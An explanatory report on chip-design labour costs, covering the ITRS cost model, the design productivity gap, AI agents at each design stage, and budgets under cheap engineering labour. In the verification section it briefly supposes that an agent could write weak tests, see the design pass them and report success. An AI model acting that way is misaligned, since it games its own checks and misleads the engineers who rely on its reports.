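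Some software work is hard to separate from verification. When engineers boot an operating system on an emulator, they test the software and the hardware together, and a crash may come from either. One company might count that time as verification and another as software. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies now often know what software a chip will run and want to check it before manufacture, sometimes before they have an emulator ready.

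Software can take a small share of the effort if most of it already exists. Semiconductor Engineering cites the large supply of tools for Arm processors and, increasingly, for RISC-V, a free instruction set. A company that builds a server processor with Arm cores can use existing compilers and operating systems, and mainly has to write firmware and drivers. A second chip with the same instructions and interfaces needs even less new software.

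Chips that do only one thing, such as a Bitcoin miner or Taalas's HC1, also need little software. Epiphany-V is fully programmable, but because it could use existing tools, software took only about a tenth of the project's hours.

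## How earlier design automation reduced engineering effort

Software already does much of the work that chip designers once did by hand. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers drew layouts on graph paper, and technicians cut the shapes into sheets of red film with craft knives. Intel still designed its 8080 processor this way, according to Wong and colleagues. In 1987 Synopsys released the first commercial logic synthesis program, and engineers no longer had to choose every gate themselves.

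The best-known estimate of the labour such advances saved comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast sponsored by chip industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. *A New Design Cost Model for the 2001 ITRS* (Kahng and Smith, 2002) presented the cost model behind the estimate. The model's most quoted result is that a chip for a portable consumer device cost about $40 million to design in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances of 1993 to 2009. That comparison is misleading in several ways, but the model is still useful for working out where the savings came from and what companies did with them.

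### The roadmap's cost model

The model calculates the cost of designing a chip's hardware as

$$C = \frac{N}{P}\,(w + t)$$

where $N$ is the number of logic gates, $P$ is the number of gates one designer completes in a year, $w$ is the yearly cost of an engineer and $t$ is the yearly cost of that engineer's tools. $N/P$ is therefore the effort in designer-years, which also covers verification. A new tool or method lowers the cost by raising $P$.

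ITRS's *Design* (2001) models design costs from 1990, when a designer completed 4,000 gates a year, according to Gartner. An engineer then cost $181,568 a year in salary and overheads, plus $99,301 for tools. The model raises these amounts by 5 and 3.9 per cent a year respectively, to about $310,000 and $151,000 in 2001. By then a designer completed 91,000 gates a year, so a 3-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser took 33 designer-years and cost about $15 million. At 1990 productivity, it would have taken 750 designer-years and cost over $340 million.

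The table lists the steps up to 2009, as ITRS's *Design* (2011) gives them.

| Year | Tool or method | Assumed gain | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL design (starting point) | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Automatic placement and routing by the design team | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who take a block all the way from RTL to layout | 64% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of blocks under 75,000 gates | 340% | 40,000 |
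| 1999 | Reuse of blocks up to 1 million gates | 39% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 64% | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 37.5% | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a level above RTL | 60% | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks over 1 million gates | 200% | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores on one chip | 100% | 1,200,000 |

### The $7.7 billion chip

The consumer chip of 2011 had 48.9 million gates. At 1.2 million gates per designer-year, it took 41 designer-years, and designing the hardware cost $25.7 million. At 4,000 gates per designer-year, it would have taken more than 12,000 designer-years and cost $7.708 billion. Both calculations use the same chip and the same price for a designer-year, so the costs differ by the same factor of 300 as the productivity rates. The higher figure comes from multiplying the assumed productivity gains together,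 so it isn't separate evidence that those gains are right.

The usual version of the claim gives a smaller ratio because it includes software in only one of the two costs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, a post by Frank Schirrmeister that promotes Cadence's verification tools, compares the $7.7 billion with about $40 million, a ratio of about 190. But the $40 million includes $14.1 million of software, while the $7.7 billion covers only hardware. Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* correctly compares the $7.7 billion with $25.7 million, the cost of the hardware alone. The software figure also depends on an assumption that new tools had quadrupled programmers' productivity in 2011 itself. Without that gain, the software would have cost about $56 million.

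No company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a phone. With the methods of 1990, the same 41 designer-years would have produced about 163,000 gates, and a company would probably have built something closer to that and done without most of the functions. ITRS itself concedes that without better tools, designers might have had to settle for "less valuable content". The calculation gets more absurd as chips grow. AMD's MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors, and a designer completed 16,000 a year in 1990, so it would have taken 20 million designer-years. At $300,000 each, that is $6 trillion. (Many of those transistors are memory, which the roadmap's gate counts leave out, but excluding them wouldn't make the answer sensible.)

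The result also depends on which advances one removes. Kahng, Lee and Li report in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* that the 2013 roadmap put the cost of designing that year's chip at $45.4 million, or $1 billion without the advances since 2000. The roadmap's figures don't always match its own formula. The 2009 ITRS edition gives $15.7 million for the hardware and about $1.8 billion without the advances, although a 300-fold gain in productivity would make the second figure $4.7 billion.

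### Reuse and automation

Most of the 300-fold productivity gain comes from reuse. The three steps that let engineers reuse increasingly large blocks multiply productivity by 4.4, 1.39 and 3, or about 18 in total. Filling a chip with identical cores doubles it, and the five remaining steps multiply it by about 8.

Software accounts for only part of that factor of 8. One step is a change in how companies divide the work, making one engineer responsible for a block from RTL to layout. Another is modelling above RTL, which the 2001 edition called the electronic system-level methodology. Semiconductor Engineering lists it among the forecast technologies that never came about. Excluding these two steps, new design and verification software accounts for a factor of about three.

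Three is probably too low for automation as a whole. The model starts in 1990, when engineers already had logic synthesis, so it leaves out what may have been the largest gain. Reuse also depends on software, because a synthesis program can translate an old block of RTL into the gates of a new process. Still, a company that reuses a block avoids work that somebody has already done and paid for. The model includes the saving on the later chip but no separate cost for making the block reusable.

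### How good the estimates are

ITRS asked Gartner to measure productivity in 1990 and to estimate what each later step added. A Japanese working group estimated that a designer completed 360,000 gates of new logic in 1999, or 720,000 with reuse. These estimates are 6 to 12 times Gartner's figure of 56,000 for the same year. A footnote in ITRS's *Design* (2003) attributes the gap to different market segments, where engineers customise their circuits to different degrees. That explanation is reasonable, but it means no single productivity figure applies to the whole industry.

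Some of the assumed gains stayed the same when the technology behind them changed. The 2001 ITRS edition predicted that an "intelligent testbench", software that would divide up a design and verify the parts automatically, would raise productivity by 37.5 per cent in 2003. The 2007 edition attributes the same 2003 gain to an ordinary set of verification tools. It schedules the intelligent testbench for 2011, with another gain of 37.5 per cent, and the 2011 edition moves it to 2012. One would expect measured gains to change when ITRS replaced one technology with another.

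In *DAC 2011* (2011), the consultancy Semico, which sells its own reports on chip costs, criticised the roadmap's cost chart. Several people at an industry conference had told Semico's analyst that the data came from one company and a single design. Kahng, who co-chaired the roadmap's design group, presents the cost model as an example of the group's advocacy for design software and research at a time when funding for both had stagnated.

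The 2011 edition also forecast productivity up to 2025, so the model can be tested. It expected a designer to complete 95 million gates a year by then, partly because software would be able to turn specifications into finished designs. It also expected a consumer chip in 2026 to have about 2 billion gates, which would take only 21 designer-years at that rate. Xiaomi's programme probably spent around 1,600 person-years on chips other than the T1 before the O1's tape-out, and even the more modest Jalapeño probably took 200 to 500. Not all of Xiaomi's effort went into the hardware of one chip, but no reasonable adjustment would bring it down to 21. The expected gains either came much later or were far smaller than ITRS assumed.

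### The productivity gap

Many people in the industry believe that design tools have improved too slowly. At the growth rates that Wong and colleagues give, 50 per cent a year for complexity and 20 per cent for productivity, effort grows by 25 per cent a year. It would then double every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.25} \approx 3.1 \text{ years}$$

The warning dates from 1997, when the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* described a "design productivity crisis" with growth rates of 60 and 20 per cent. The industry research consortium SEMATECH gave rates of 40 and 20 per cent that same year, according to Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013). The table shows what each pair of rates would imply if it had held from 1997 to 2026.

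| Complexity growth | Productivity growth | Effort doubles every | Effort in 2026 compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2.4 years | 4,200 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.1 years | 650 times |
| 40% | 20% | 4.5 years | 87 times |

A project with 20 engineers in 1997 would now need about 1,700 at the lowest of these rates. At the rate Wong and colleagues give, it would need 13,000, well above the roughly 8,000 designers Apple employs for all its chips.

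Teams have grown much more slowly than 25 per cent a year. In the Siemens surveys, the number of designers and verification engineers on an average custom-chip project roughly doubled between 2007 and 2022, whereas growth at 25 per cent a year would have made it 28 times as large. Foster concluded in 2013 that the industry had never felt the effects of the gap.

However, the surveys mostly cover small and medium-sized projects, and estimates for the leading edge are closer to the warning. Gartner's estimate of 500 engineer-years for a 7nm SoC is five times its estimate for 28nm. Production on the two nodes began about seven years apart, so effort grew by about 26 per cent a year. But Gartner made both estimates in 2016, before 7nm production began, so the comparison exaggerates the rise, as the IBS chart does. Ron Collett, whose company Numetrics measures design productivity, also saw teams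 growing. He wrote in *The rise and fall of productivity* (2010) that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to chip complexity.

Industry-wide spending on design tools doesn't suggest runaway growth in engineering effort either. Kahng and colleagues found that EDA companies' revenue stayed at just over 2 per cent of chip sales for about two decades. If engineering effort had doubled every three years across the industry, spending on tools would probably have grown as a share of chip sales. This is only indirect evidence, because the industry could have put more effort into each chip while designing fewer of them.

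The gap is smaller than the growth rates imply, partly because transistor counts overstate the design work. Numetrics points out that neither transistor nor gate counts reflect how difficult a circuit is to design, and the counts include memory, copied blocks and licensed IP. If the number of transistors rises by 50 per cent a year but the part engineers must design from scratch rises by only 25 per cent, effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

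Companies can also leave some of the available transistors unused. SEMATECH's 40 per cent figure measured only the growth in what factories could make. According to Kahng and colleagues, each new node allowed designers to fit twice as many transistors into the same area, but from 2007 leading-edge products achieved only about 1.6 times as many.

The 20 per cent figure for annual productivity growth is doubtful. In the roadmap's table, productivity grows by an average of 31 per cent a year from 1990 to 2011, a 300-fold rise. At 20 per cent a year it would have risen 46-fold, and the estimated cost of the chip would have been about $1.2 billion instead of $7.7 billion. People who quote both the 20 per cent and the $7.7 billion are relying on incompatible estimates.

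### Where the savings went

The roadmap's examples show what companies did with higher productivity. The table gives the example chip's hardware cost, in millions of dollars, in five editions of the roadmap. Designer-years are the number of gates divided by each year's productivity.

| Edition | Logic gates | Designer-years | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.0 million | 33 | 15.1 |
| 2003 | 4.9 million | 39 | 20.1 |
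| 2007 | 17.0 million | 28 | 15.5 |
| 2009 | 31.6 million | 26 | 15.7 |
| 2011 | 48.9 million | 41 | 25.7 |

Between 2001 and 2011, the cost of designing one gate fell from about $5 to 53 cents. But the example chip grew to 16 times as many gates, so its total design cost rose by 70 per cent. Although productivity rose 13-fold, the larger chip still took slightly more work to design than the old one.

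These figures come from modelled chips rather than company accounts, and the effort stays flat because of the productivity assumed. The direction is still probably right, because the surveys and Collett's measurements also show teams growing while their tools improved. A company can use better tools to cut its design costs, as Olofsson did with Epiphany-V. But if its competitors use the same tools to add functions, customers may not want a chip that has stayed the same size.

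Some of the gain from design automation went into better chips as well as larger ones. Kahng and colleagues ran four versions of a leading placement and routing program, released between 2010 and 2015, on three small designs. On a 45nm process, the oldest version's layouts had 13 per cent more wire and used 9 per cent more power than the newest version's. On a 28nm process, the two oldest versions left more than 5,000 rule violations in the one design tested, while the later versions could complete that design. The newest version gave engineers better layouts and let them move to a newer node, but it didn't necessarily save them hours.

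Engineering work also shifted to the stages that design software had not automated. By 2001, ITRS reported that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers, and that software routinely made up 80 per cent of the cost of developing embedded systems, the computers built into other products. In the model, software for the consumer chip cost $24.0 million in 2007 and $29.6 million in 2009, much more than the hardware in both years.

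DARPA's CRAFT programme aimed to cut the time needed to design complex chips with both analog and digital circuits, on processes below 20nm, from years to months without reducing performance for a given amount of power. Kahng and colleagues describe a possible route from 130 weeks to 30, partly by using machine learning to predict which tool settings would work, so that engineers could finish a layout in one pass. With a team of the same size, that would save 77 per cent of the labour. The reduction was still a target in 2016, and it depended on designers keeping the chip's specification fixed while their tools improved.

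## AI agents in chip design in 2025 and 2026: which stages they shorten

In 2026, several groups used AI agents to turn a written specification into a finished chip layout in hours or days. The designs were small, and no foundry seems to have made any of them. On commercial chips, companies report savings mostly in verification and debugging, and nearly all the figures come from firms that sell the agents. No chip company appears to have published how many person-years agents saved on a whole leading-edge design.

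Chip-design agents run design tools, read the output and use a large language model to decide what to do next. Older design software performs one step, such as synthesis, and leaves those decisions to an engineer. Agents do best at stages where another program can quickly check their answers.

### Small designs from specification to layout

Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, took 12 hours to produce VerCore, a simple 32-bit processor core. According to the paper *Design Conductor*, the agent's only instructions were a 219-word requirements document, and it had access to Spike, a trusted software simulator of RISC-V processors. The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, coded and tested each module, and compared the assembled processor with Spike until the two agreed. It then laid out the core and rewrote the RTL wherever the timing was too slow. The final design reached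 1.48 GHz in timing analysis, against a target of 1.6 GHz.

The requirements document had to be very precise. For example, it set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes delivered a much slower processor, because nothing else required it to measure cycles per instruction.

*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of its own system, which had to design a minimal processor, then a faster one, and finally a small SoC with memory, a timer and several interfaces. The system divides the work among four agents. One plans and runs the tools, another checks the results, a third diagnoses failures and writes repair instructions, and the fourth condenses the project's history so that the model receives only what it currently needs. Over 16 sessions, the system fixed 12 recorded problems without human intervention after the start.

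Some in the industry objected that VerCore was an easy test, since the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Verkor calls this objection specious, but its next project is better evidence against it. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model stores about the text so far. They knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. The agent worked from the research paper, a software version of the method and about a page of instructions.

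| | VerCore | ChipOmni's SoC | VerTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | November 2026 | May 2026 |
| Process | ASAP7, an academic 7nm kit | Probably 130nm, judging by its 1.8-volt supply | FPGA; size estimated for TSMC 16nm |
| Size | 0.0028 mm² without caches | 5.42 mm² | About 5.7 mm² |
| Clock | 1.48 GHz | 25 MHz | 125 MHz on the FPGA |
| Duration | 12 hours | 16 sessions | 80 hours |

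These designs are tiny compared with commercial processors. Taalas's HC1 has about 290,000 times the area of VerCore. ChipOmni's SoC has 224,181 logic cells, and designing them would have taken about two and a half designer-years at the rate ITRS assumed for 2001. But about 60 per cent of the logic is the register file, which is simple and repetitive, so one designer-year is a fairer estimate. An engineer today could also start from a free RISC-V core and finish much sooner.

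Verkor publishes only relative costs. Language-model usage cost 12 times as much for VerTQ as for VerCore. If VerCore used 20 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) at an assumed 50 cents per million, its usage would have cost $10,000 and VerTQ's $120,000. The VerTQ figure is less than half the cost of employing one engineer for a year.

### Architecture

Architects usually compare design alternatives using rough models, but agents can build many of the alternatives and measure them. *A3D* (2026), a paper on agents that design accelerators, describes a tool that takes a list of options for each feature, generates every combination and writes the synthesis settings for each. Four options for each of five features make 1,024 combinations, which one server could synthesize in about a week if each took ten minutes.

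Design Conductor similarly took several versions of VerCore all the way to a layout. Some versions lost one clock cycle at a branch and others lost two. The one-cycle version has a longer chain of logic, but the agent concluded from the layouts that this version could still meet the clock target. A human team would normally rely on experience to choose between them, because laying out both versions takes too much work.

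The agent was weaker at judging which ideas were worth trying. When one version of its design was too slow, it began to rebuild the pipeline before looking for simpler causes, and Verkor concluded that experienced architects still had to guide it. The second version of the agent had better judgment. It arranged VerTQ to fit an FPGA made of four separate dies, with few signals crossing the slow connections between them. But it sometimes aimed for unrealistic clock speeds, and Verkor's engineers still decided what to build, how fast it should run and which model to demonstrate it with.

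None of this work measures how much of an architect's time the agents save. The direct saving would be small, because architecture takes only about 5 per cent of the hardware effort in the hypothetical 3nm accelerator. Agents could save more by finding a simpler architecture that needs less RTL and verification.

### Writing RTL

Language models write short pieces of RTL well. By 2024, two agents had solved more than 90 per cent of the problems in VerilogEval, a widely used benchmark (*RTL-BenchLS*, 2026). But older benchmarks like this one resemble student exercises. In RTLLM, another of them, the median design has 52 lines of code and synthesises to 121 logic cells (*AIChipBench*, 2026).

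Researchers have responded with harder tests. CVDP has 783 problems in 13 categories, including debugging and verification. Some of them require an agent to edit files and run tools, according to *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026). In *AIChipBench*, agents must design accelerators that run small language models and produce exactly the right outputs, including on inputs the agents haven't seen. Its results come from 9,136 attempts at 13 tasks.

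The people in these projects now do less of the detailed work. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025) described two simple processors that took about a million tokens each. Engineers had to help the agent, especially with debugging and synthesis. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (October 2026) described agents that wrote the RTL, verified it and tuned it using measurements from an FPGA board. The person in charge set the goals, suggested features such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop.

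Agents also reduce the effort of restructuring finished RTL. Verkor had Design Conductor build an encryption circuit for an FPGA and then asked for the same circuit in the academic 7nm process. The agent rebuilt the central blocks and spread the work over a 60-stage pipeline, which reached 3.2 GHz in simulation. Krishna and colleagues point out that changing such a pipeline by hand takes considerable effort and easily introduces errors.

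Few figures show how much companies save. Synopsys (2025) reported that early-career engineers at an AI infrastructure firm became 35 per cent more productive, but Synopsys sells the tool they used and doesn't name the firm. The same gain across all 90 person-years of RTL work on the invented accelerator would save about 23 person-years, or nearly 5 per cent of the hardware effort, though experienced designers may well gain less.

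### Verification

The biggest claims concern verification. In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a workflow in AgentEngineer, its family of agents, and claimed that the workflow reaches validated RTL "up to 50X faster" and improves coverage by another 20 per cent. A coordinating agent derives the verification goals from the specification and the design, then assigns tasks to specialised agents. These write a test plan, generate tests, run the simulator, look for coverage gaps and trace failures, repeating the steps until coverage is high enough.

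Synopsys timed only the work that ends in validated RTL, not a whole chip project. The figure of 50 is a best case, since Synopsys wrote "up to". A footnote gives the baseline as traditional verification without AgentEngineer, but Synopsys doesn't state the design, node, team size or number of hours, so the claim can't be converted into person-years.

Leodex's *Cadence ChipStack AI Super Agent cuts chip verification from weeks to hours* reports Cadence's claim that its ChipStack agent cut a five-week validation cycle to less than a day, a 40-fold reduction. Five weeks is 840 hours, and a fortieth of that is 21 hours, so the ratio seems to include nights and weekends when no engineer was working. One engineer works about 200 hours in five weeks, so the ratio in working hours is closer to ten. Calculating the labour saved would also require subtracting the time engineers spend preparing the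 agent's inputs and reviewing its results.

Published tests show more modest results. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write assertions, statements that a formal tool can try to prove, for 83 real designs. About 95 per cent were valid code, and the tool proved 58 per cent of them, but the assertions caught only 18 per cent of the faults the researchers planted in the designs. In a separate test with GPT-4o, now an old model, nearly 98 per cent of ChipOmni's test environments compiled on the first attempt, but only 56 per cent accepted a design known to be correct.

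Newer models would probably get better results, but an agent's tests are harder to check than its RTL. Tests can expose errors in RTL, while checking the tests themselves requires a correct design for comparison. Benchmarks provide one, but a real project does not have one yet, so an agent can write weak tests, find that the design passes them all, and report success.

Verkor's projects avoided this problem because each had a trusted reference: Spike for the processor, a standard cryptography library for the encryption circuit and existing software for TurboQuant. Verification was still expensive. The agent checked one unit for adding and subtracting numbers with 918,000 test inputs, and the tokens used for that unit cost twice as much as those for the whole VerCore processor.

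Verkor also had too few servers for Design Conductor to simulate VerTQ with a context longer than 64 tokens. Krishna and colleagues suggest that an emulator or a larger server farm would allow tests with around 32,000 tokens, which is closer to how customers would use the chip.

### Debugging

An agent can take over debugging, a verification engineer's most time-consuming task, as Design Conductor did with a bug in VerCore. A test program failed because the third value the processor stored went to the wrong register. Design Conductor converted the recorded signals into a table, wrote a short Python script to compare them with Spike's record, and decoded the instructions around the failure. It found that the processor had correctly jumped to another part of the program but had not discarded the instructions it had already fetched. It then corrected the RTL and reran the test.

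Engineers testing a commercial chip first have to decide which failures to look at. In AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026), Alex Starr, who leads the company's applied AI work, writes that a round of tests can involve millions of simulations and produce thousands of issues. Engineers used to sort many of these by hand. AMD's agents group similar failures and help set priorities, so the team can resolve more of them in each cycle. Starr gives no figures for this improvement and says that people and established tools still check the results.

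The best figure for debugging comes from Synopsys (2026), in an announcement with AMD and Microsoft. In early evaluations, its debugging workflow shortened the debug cycle by 25 to 40 per cent. This is still a vendor's figure, but it is far more modest than 50-fold, and AMD is evaluating the workflow for its next products.

If the invented accelerator's team spends 41 per cent of its verification effort on debugging, the share in the 2020 Siemens survey, debugging takes about 107 of its 260 verification person-years. If labour falls by the same proportion as the cycle time, the agents save 27 to 43 person-years, or $8 million to $13 million. That is between 5 and 9 per cent of the hardware effort, from debugging alone. The actual saving could be smaller, because the cycle may be shorter only because computers run overnight, not because engineers work fewer hours.

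### Physical design

Engineers used other kinds of machine learning in physical design before they used language models. Cadence's Cerebrus, launched in 2021, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find good settings for the layout tools. An engineer sets the targets, and Cerebrus runs the tools many times with different settings.

Google's AlphaChip is better known and more controversial. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that it could place a chip's large memory blocks in under six hours, matching or beating human experts. Kahng's group rebuilt the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped an important training step and used too little computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand in 2024, with an addendum. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations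 of its TPU accelerators, but outsiders can't repeat the original comparison because Google keeps its chip blocks secret. The dispute was mostly about which software places blocks best, so it is little evidence of how much labour AlphaChip saves.

Newer agents can change the design as well as the settings. *TicTacBench* (2026) tests this with 30 circuits that are too slow. The agent reads the timing reports, finds the slowest path and rewrites the RTL behind it. A formal tool then checks that the new circuit behaves like the old one, and a rerun of the whole layout shows whether the timing has improved. Physical design engineers and RTL designers otherwise pass this work back and forth.

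Agents sometimes choose a harder fix than the problem needs. Krishna and colleagues saw Design Conductor propose complicated RTL changes for problems that a small edit to a layout script would have solved.

Siemens's *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* describes using its Fuse agent for library characterisation, which means simulating every cell in a library to find its speed and power use at each corner. An engineer tells the agent to characterise the library, fix any problems and ask no questions, then leaves it to run overnight. Siemens's conventional simulation engines check each of the agent's decisions. Siemens says the work used to take several engineers weeks and now takes days, but doesn't name the library or give its number of cells. This would mainly save time for foundries, library vendors and firms such as Apple that develop their own cells.

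For analog circuits, Synopsys claims a productivity gain of up to threefold. In a footnote, the company attributes the gain to a layout tool that the agents use, which suggests that a customer would get much of the gain without the agents.

The published layouts also leave out much of what makes a leading-edge node hard to design for. ChipOmni checked its SoC at nine corners, far fewer than a 3nm chip needs. The timing target was also very easy to meet. The slowest path took about 16 of the 40 nanoseconds available, so the SoC could have run at more than twice its clock speed.

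### Software

There is less evidence on the software that goes with a new chip. VerTQ's agent connected the simulated accelerator to vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and tested it with data from a real model. The clearest other results are from OpenAI, whose coding agent wrote fast kernels for Jalapeño.

This may be the stage where agents can save the most labour. Models are trained on far more ordinary software than RTL, and an engineer can correct a bad kernel after the chip has shipped. Kernels are also easy to check, because a program can compare their outputs with a slower version's and measure the speed. Agents can start before the chip exists, as in VerTQ's case.

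### How widely companies use AI

Most verification teams already use some AI. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants said they used it beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0 per cent said they had integrated it broadly. The most common uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage.

The survey's definition of AI covers older machine learning and optimisation methods, so the first figure may include teams that use software to choose which tests to run but use no language models.

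Participants said the main barriers were connecting AI to their existing tools, the availability and quality of their data, and trusting results they can't easily explain. Cost was not among them. The chief benefits they reported were higher productivity and faster debugging, though Siemens sells AI tools for chip design and so has an interest in that finding.

Many of the most ambitious products were also too new to affect the survey. Synopsys launched Autopilot, a platform for its AgentEngineer agents, in September 2026. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that the platform had seven specialised agents, worked with customers' own models and data, and would be generally available by the end of the year. Engineers can choose when the agents must stop for approval, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*.

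Start-ups including Cognichip and ChipAgents are in the same market, but neither of these two seems to have published results from which outsiders could calculate a labour saving. Solaiman Rahim of ChipAgents argues in *Why AI-Driven Chip Design Requires Physics-Aware Co-Optimization* (Electronic Design, 2026) that agents need to take physical effects into account to speed up development.

### Why progress differs between stages

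An agent that can check its own work can reach a good answer despite many mistakes. Design Conductor once reasoned that RTL with fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, which is wrong because RTL describes hardware that works in parallel. The error showed up in the timing report, and the agent tried something else. No tool would have caught a mistake in the specification in the same way.

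The time each check takes matters just as much. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) reports that checking whether two circuits are equivalent can take seconds, while a layout run takes hours. One server can test 8,640 ideas a day at ten seconds per check, but only eight at three hours per layout. A company that buys more servers to run more tests also needs more tool licences. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), which tests agents across several stages, builds this limit into its rules. Its smallest budget allows 40 simulations but only three full layouts.

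Faster computers speed up verification somewhat. Nvidia said in July that two common verification tools ran 1.5 times as fast on its new Vera processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Secrecy also limits agents. Companies don't publish their RTL, test environments or records of past bugs, and foundries share their PDKs only under confidentiality agreements. Researchers therefore mostly use open-source tools and old or academic processes. Siemens says general-purpose models lack specialist knowledge and can't read the file formats of its tools. A large chip company could overcome much of this by giving agents access to its own archives, so its internal results may be better than the published ones.

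| Stage | How software can check the answer | Time per check | Public examples to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Partly, with models and trial layouts | Minutes to days | Few |
| RTL | Simulation or proof against a reference | Seconds to hours | Some, mostly small |
| Verification | Coverage, which can miss weak tests | Minutes to weeks | Few |
| Debugging | Rerunning the failed test | Minutes to hours | Few |
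| Physical design | Timing and layout rules | Hours to days | Few at new nodes |
| Software | Tests and speed measurements | Seconds to minutes | Many |

The times are rough and depend on the size of the design, but they help explain where companies use AI first. Debugging has a clear test of success, so it is unsurprising that they start there. AI could save more across verification as a whole, but nobody has an automatic way to tell whether the team has missed something.

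### How near full autonomy is

Verkor expects teams with such agents to be able to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, argues that only a system that works on its own will change chip design, because its speed depends on the model rather than on people. Li works for the chip-design company Nova Silicon, and Verkor sells its agent's abilities, so both have a commercial interest in optimistic claims.

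Recent progress gives them some support. Krishna and colleagues say that the second version of Design Conductor, built in about five months and using newer models, could handle tasks 80 times as large as the first could. They report that the first version handled the code of a much more complex processor without particular difficulty. Tom's Hardware is more doubtful, because the computing required grows faster than the complexity of the design. Neither side has published a test on a chip with billions of transistors.

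EDA companies use the word "autonomous" more loosely. Synopsys (2026) labelled one of its workflows Level 4 in March, and Cadence labelled ChipStack Level 5 in June. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, sees that summer as when all three big EDA companies moved from tools that assist with single tasks to agents that run autonomously for long periods. But Burke also writes that hardware engineers regard such labels as marketing until someone proves them. Burke wants named customers and audited baselines for the 50-fold claim. Downing, in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, points out that older tools check the work of all the new agents.

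Sceptics argue that integration and trust will limit the savings even if the models keep improving. Starr says these systems are not "plug-and-play" and that the bottleneck is often whether people know how to reorganise their work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) adds that a reproducible result doesn't necessarily prove what the team needs to know about the current version of the design. Someone has to judge whether it does before the company pays for masks.

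Krishna and colleagues, who are among the optimists, call human review the major bottleneck. If agents speed up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and people do the rest as before, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If agents do 90 per cent of the work 50 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 8.5 times as fast. If they do 50 per cent of it, which is closer to the most that companies might now trust them with, the project becomes slightly less than twice as fast.

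## What would remain of the cost if engineering labour were nearly free

Human review limits how much agents can speed up a project, and the costs that aren't labour limit how much money they can save in the same way. Suppose labour makes up a share $L$ of a chip's design cost and becomes $s$ times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The remaining cost, as a fraction of the original, is

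$$R = (1-L) + \frac{L}{s}$$

If labour makes up 70 per cent of the cost of designing a chip and falls to a tenth of its price, the design still costs 37 per cent of what it did before.

| Labour's share of cost | Labour at half price | At a tenth | At a hundredth | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| 70% | 65% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 28% | 21% | 20% |

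With labour at 70 per cent of the cost, a tenfold drop in its price saves 63 per cent of the total, and a second tenfold drop saves only another 6 percentage points.

### Two budgets under cheap labour

The hypothetical 7nm start-up budgeted $64 million, of which $36 million (56 per cent) paid for engineers. It is compared here with a large 3nm SoC that takes 750 person-years of hardware work and 600 of software work, at $300,000 per person-year.

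Tools and IP for the SoC cost $80,000 per hardware person-year. This is the low end of the range Kundojjala and colleagues give, because the budget lists emulators separately. The total is $60 million, of which $45 million is for tools and $15 million is for IP. Masks cost $40 million and a respin costs $60 million, the same as for the invented accelerator.

According to Kundojjala and colleagues, customers write emulators off over five to seven years and pay $3 million to $5 million a year in software and maintenance fees for each system. If the SoC uses a $50 million installation for three of its six years, its share of the hardware cost is $25 million. Three years of fees at $5 million a year bring the total to $40 million. Servers might add another $20 million, but that figure is a guess.

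Trial wafers are cheap by comparison. *CATCH* assumes 29 cents per square millimetre for 3nm silicon, or about $20,500 per wafer, so a hundred wafers cost about $2 million. The example adds $18 million for packages, test boards and qualification.

The table gives both budgets in millions of dollars, before and after labour becomes ten times cheaper.

| Item | 7nm start-up | With cheap labour | 3nm SoC | With cheap labour |
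|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 36 | 3.6 | 405 | 40.5 |
| Tools and IP | 13 | 13 | 60 | 60 |
| Servers and emulation | 3 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Masks | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Respin | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| Wafers, packages and boards | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 31.6 | 645 | 280.5 |

With labour nearly free, the start-up would still pay 49 per cent of its original budget and the SoC company 43 per cent. If labour were completely free, they would pay 44 and 37 per cent.

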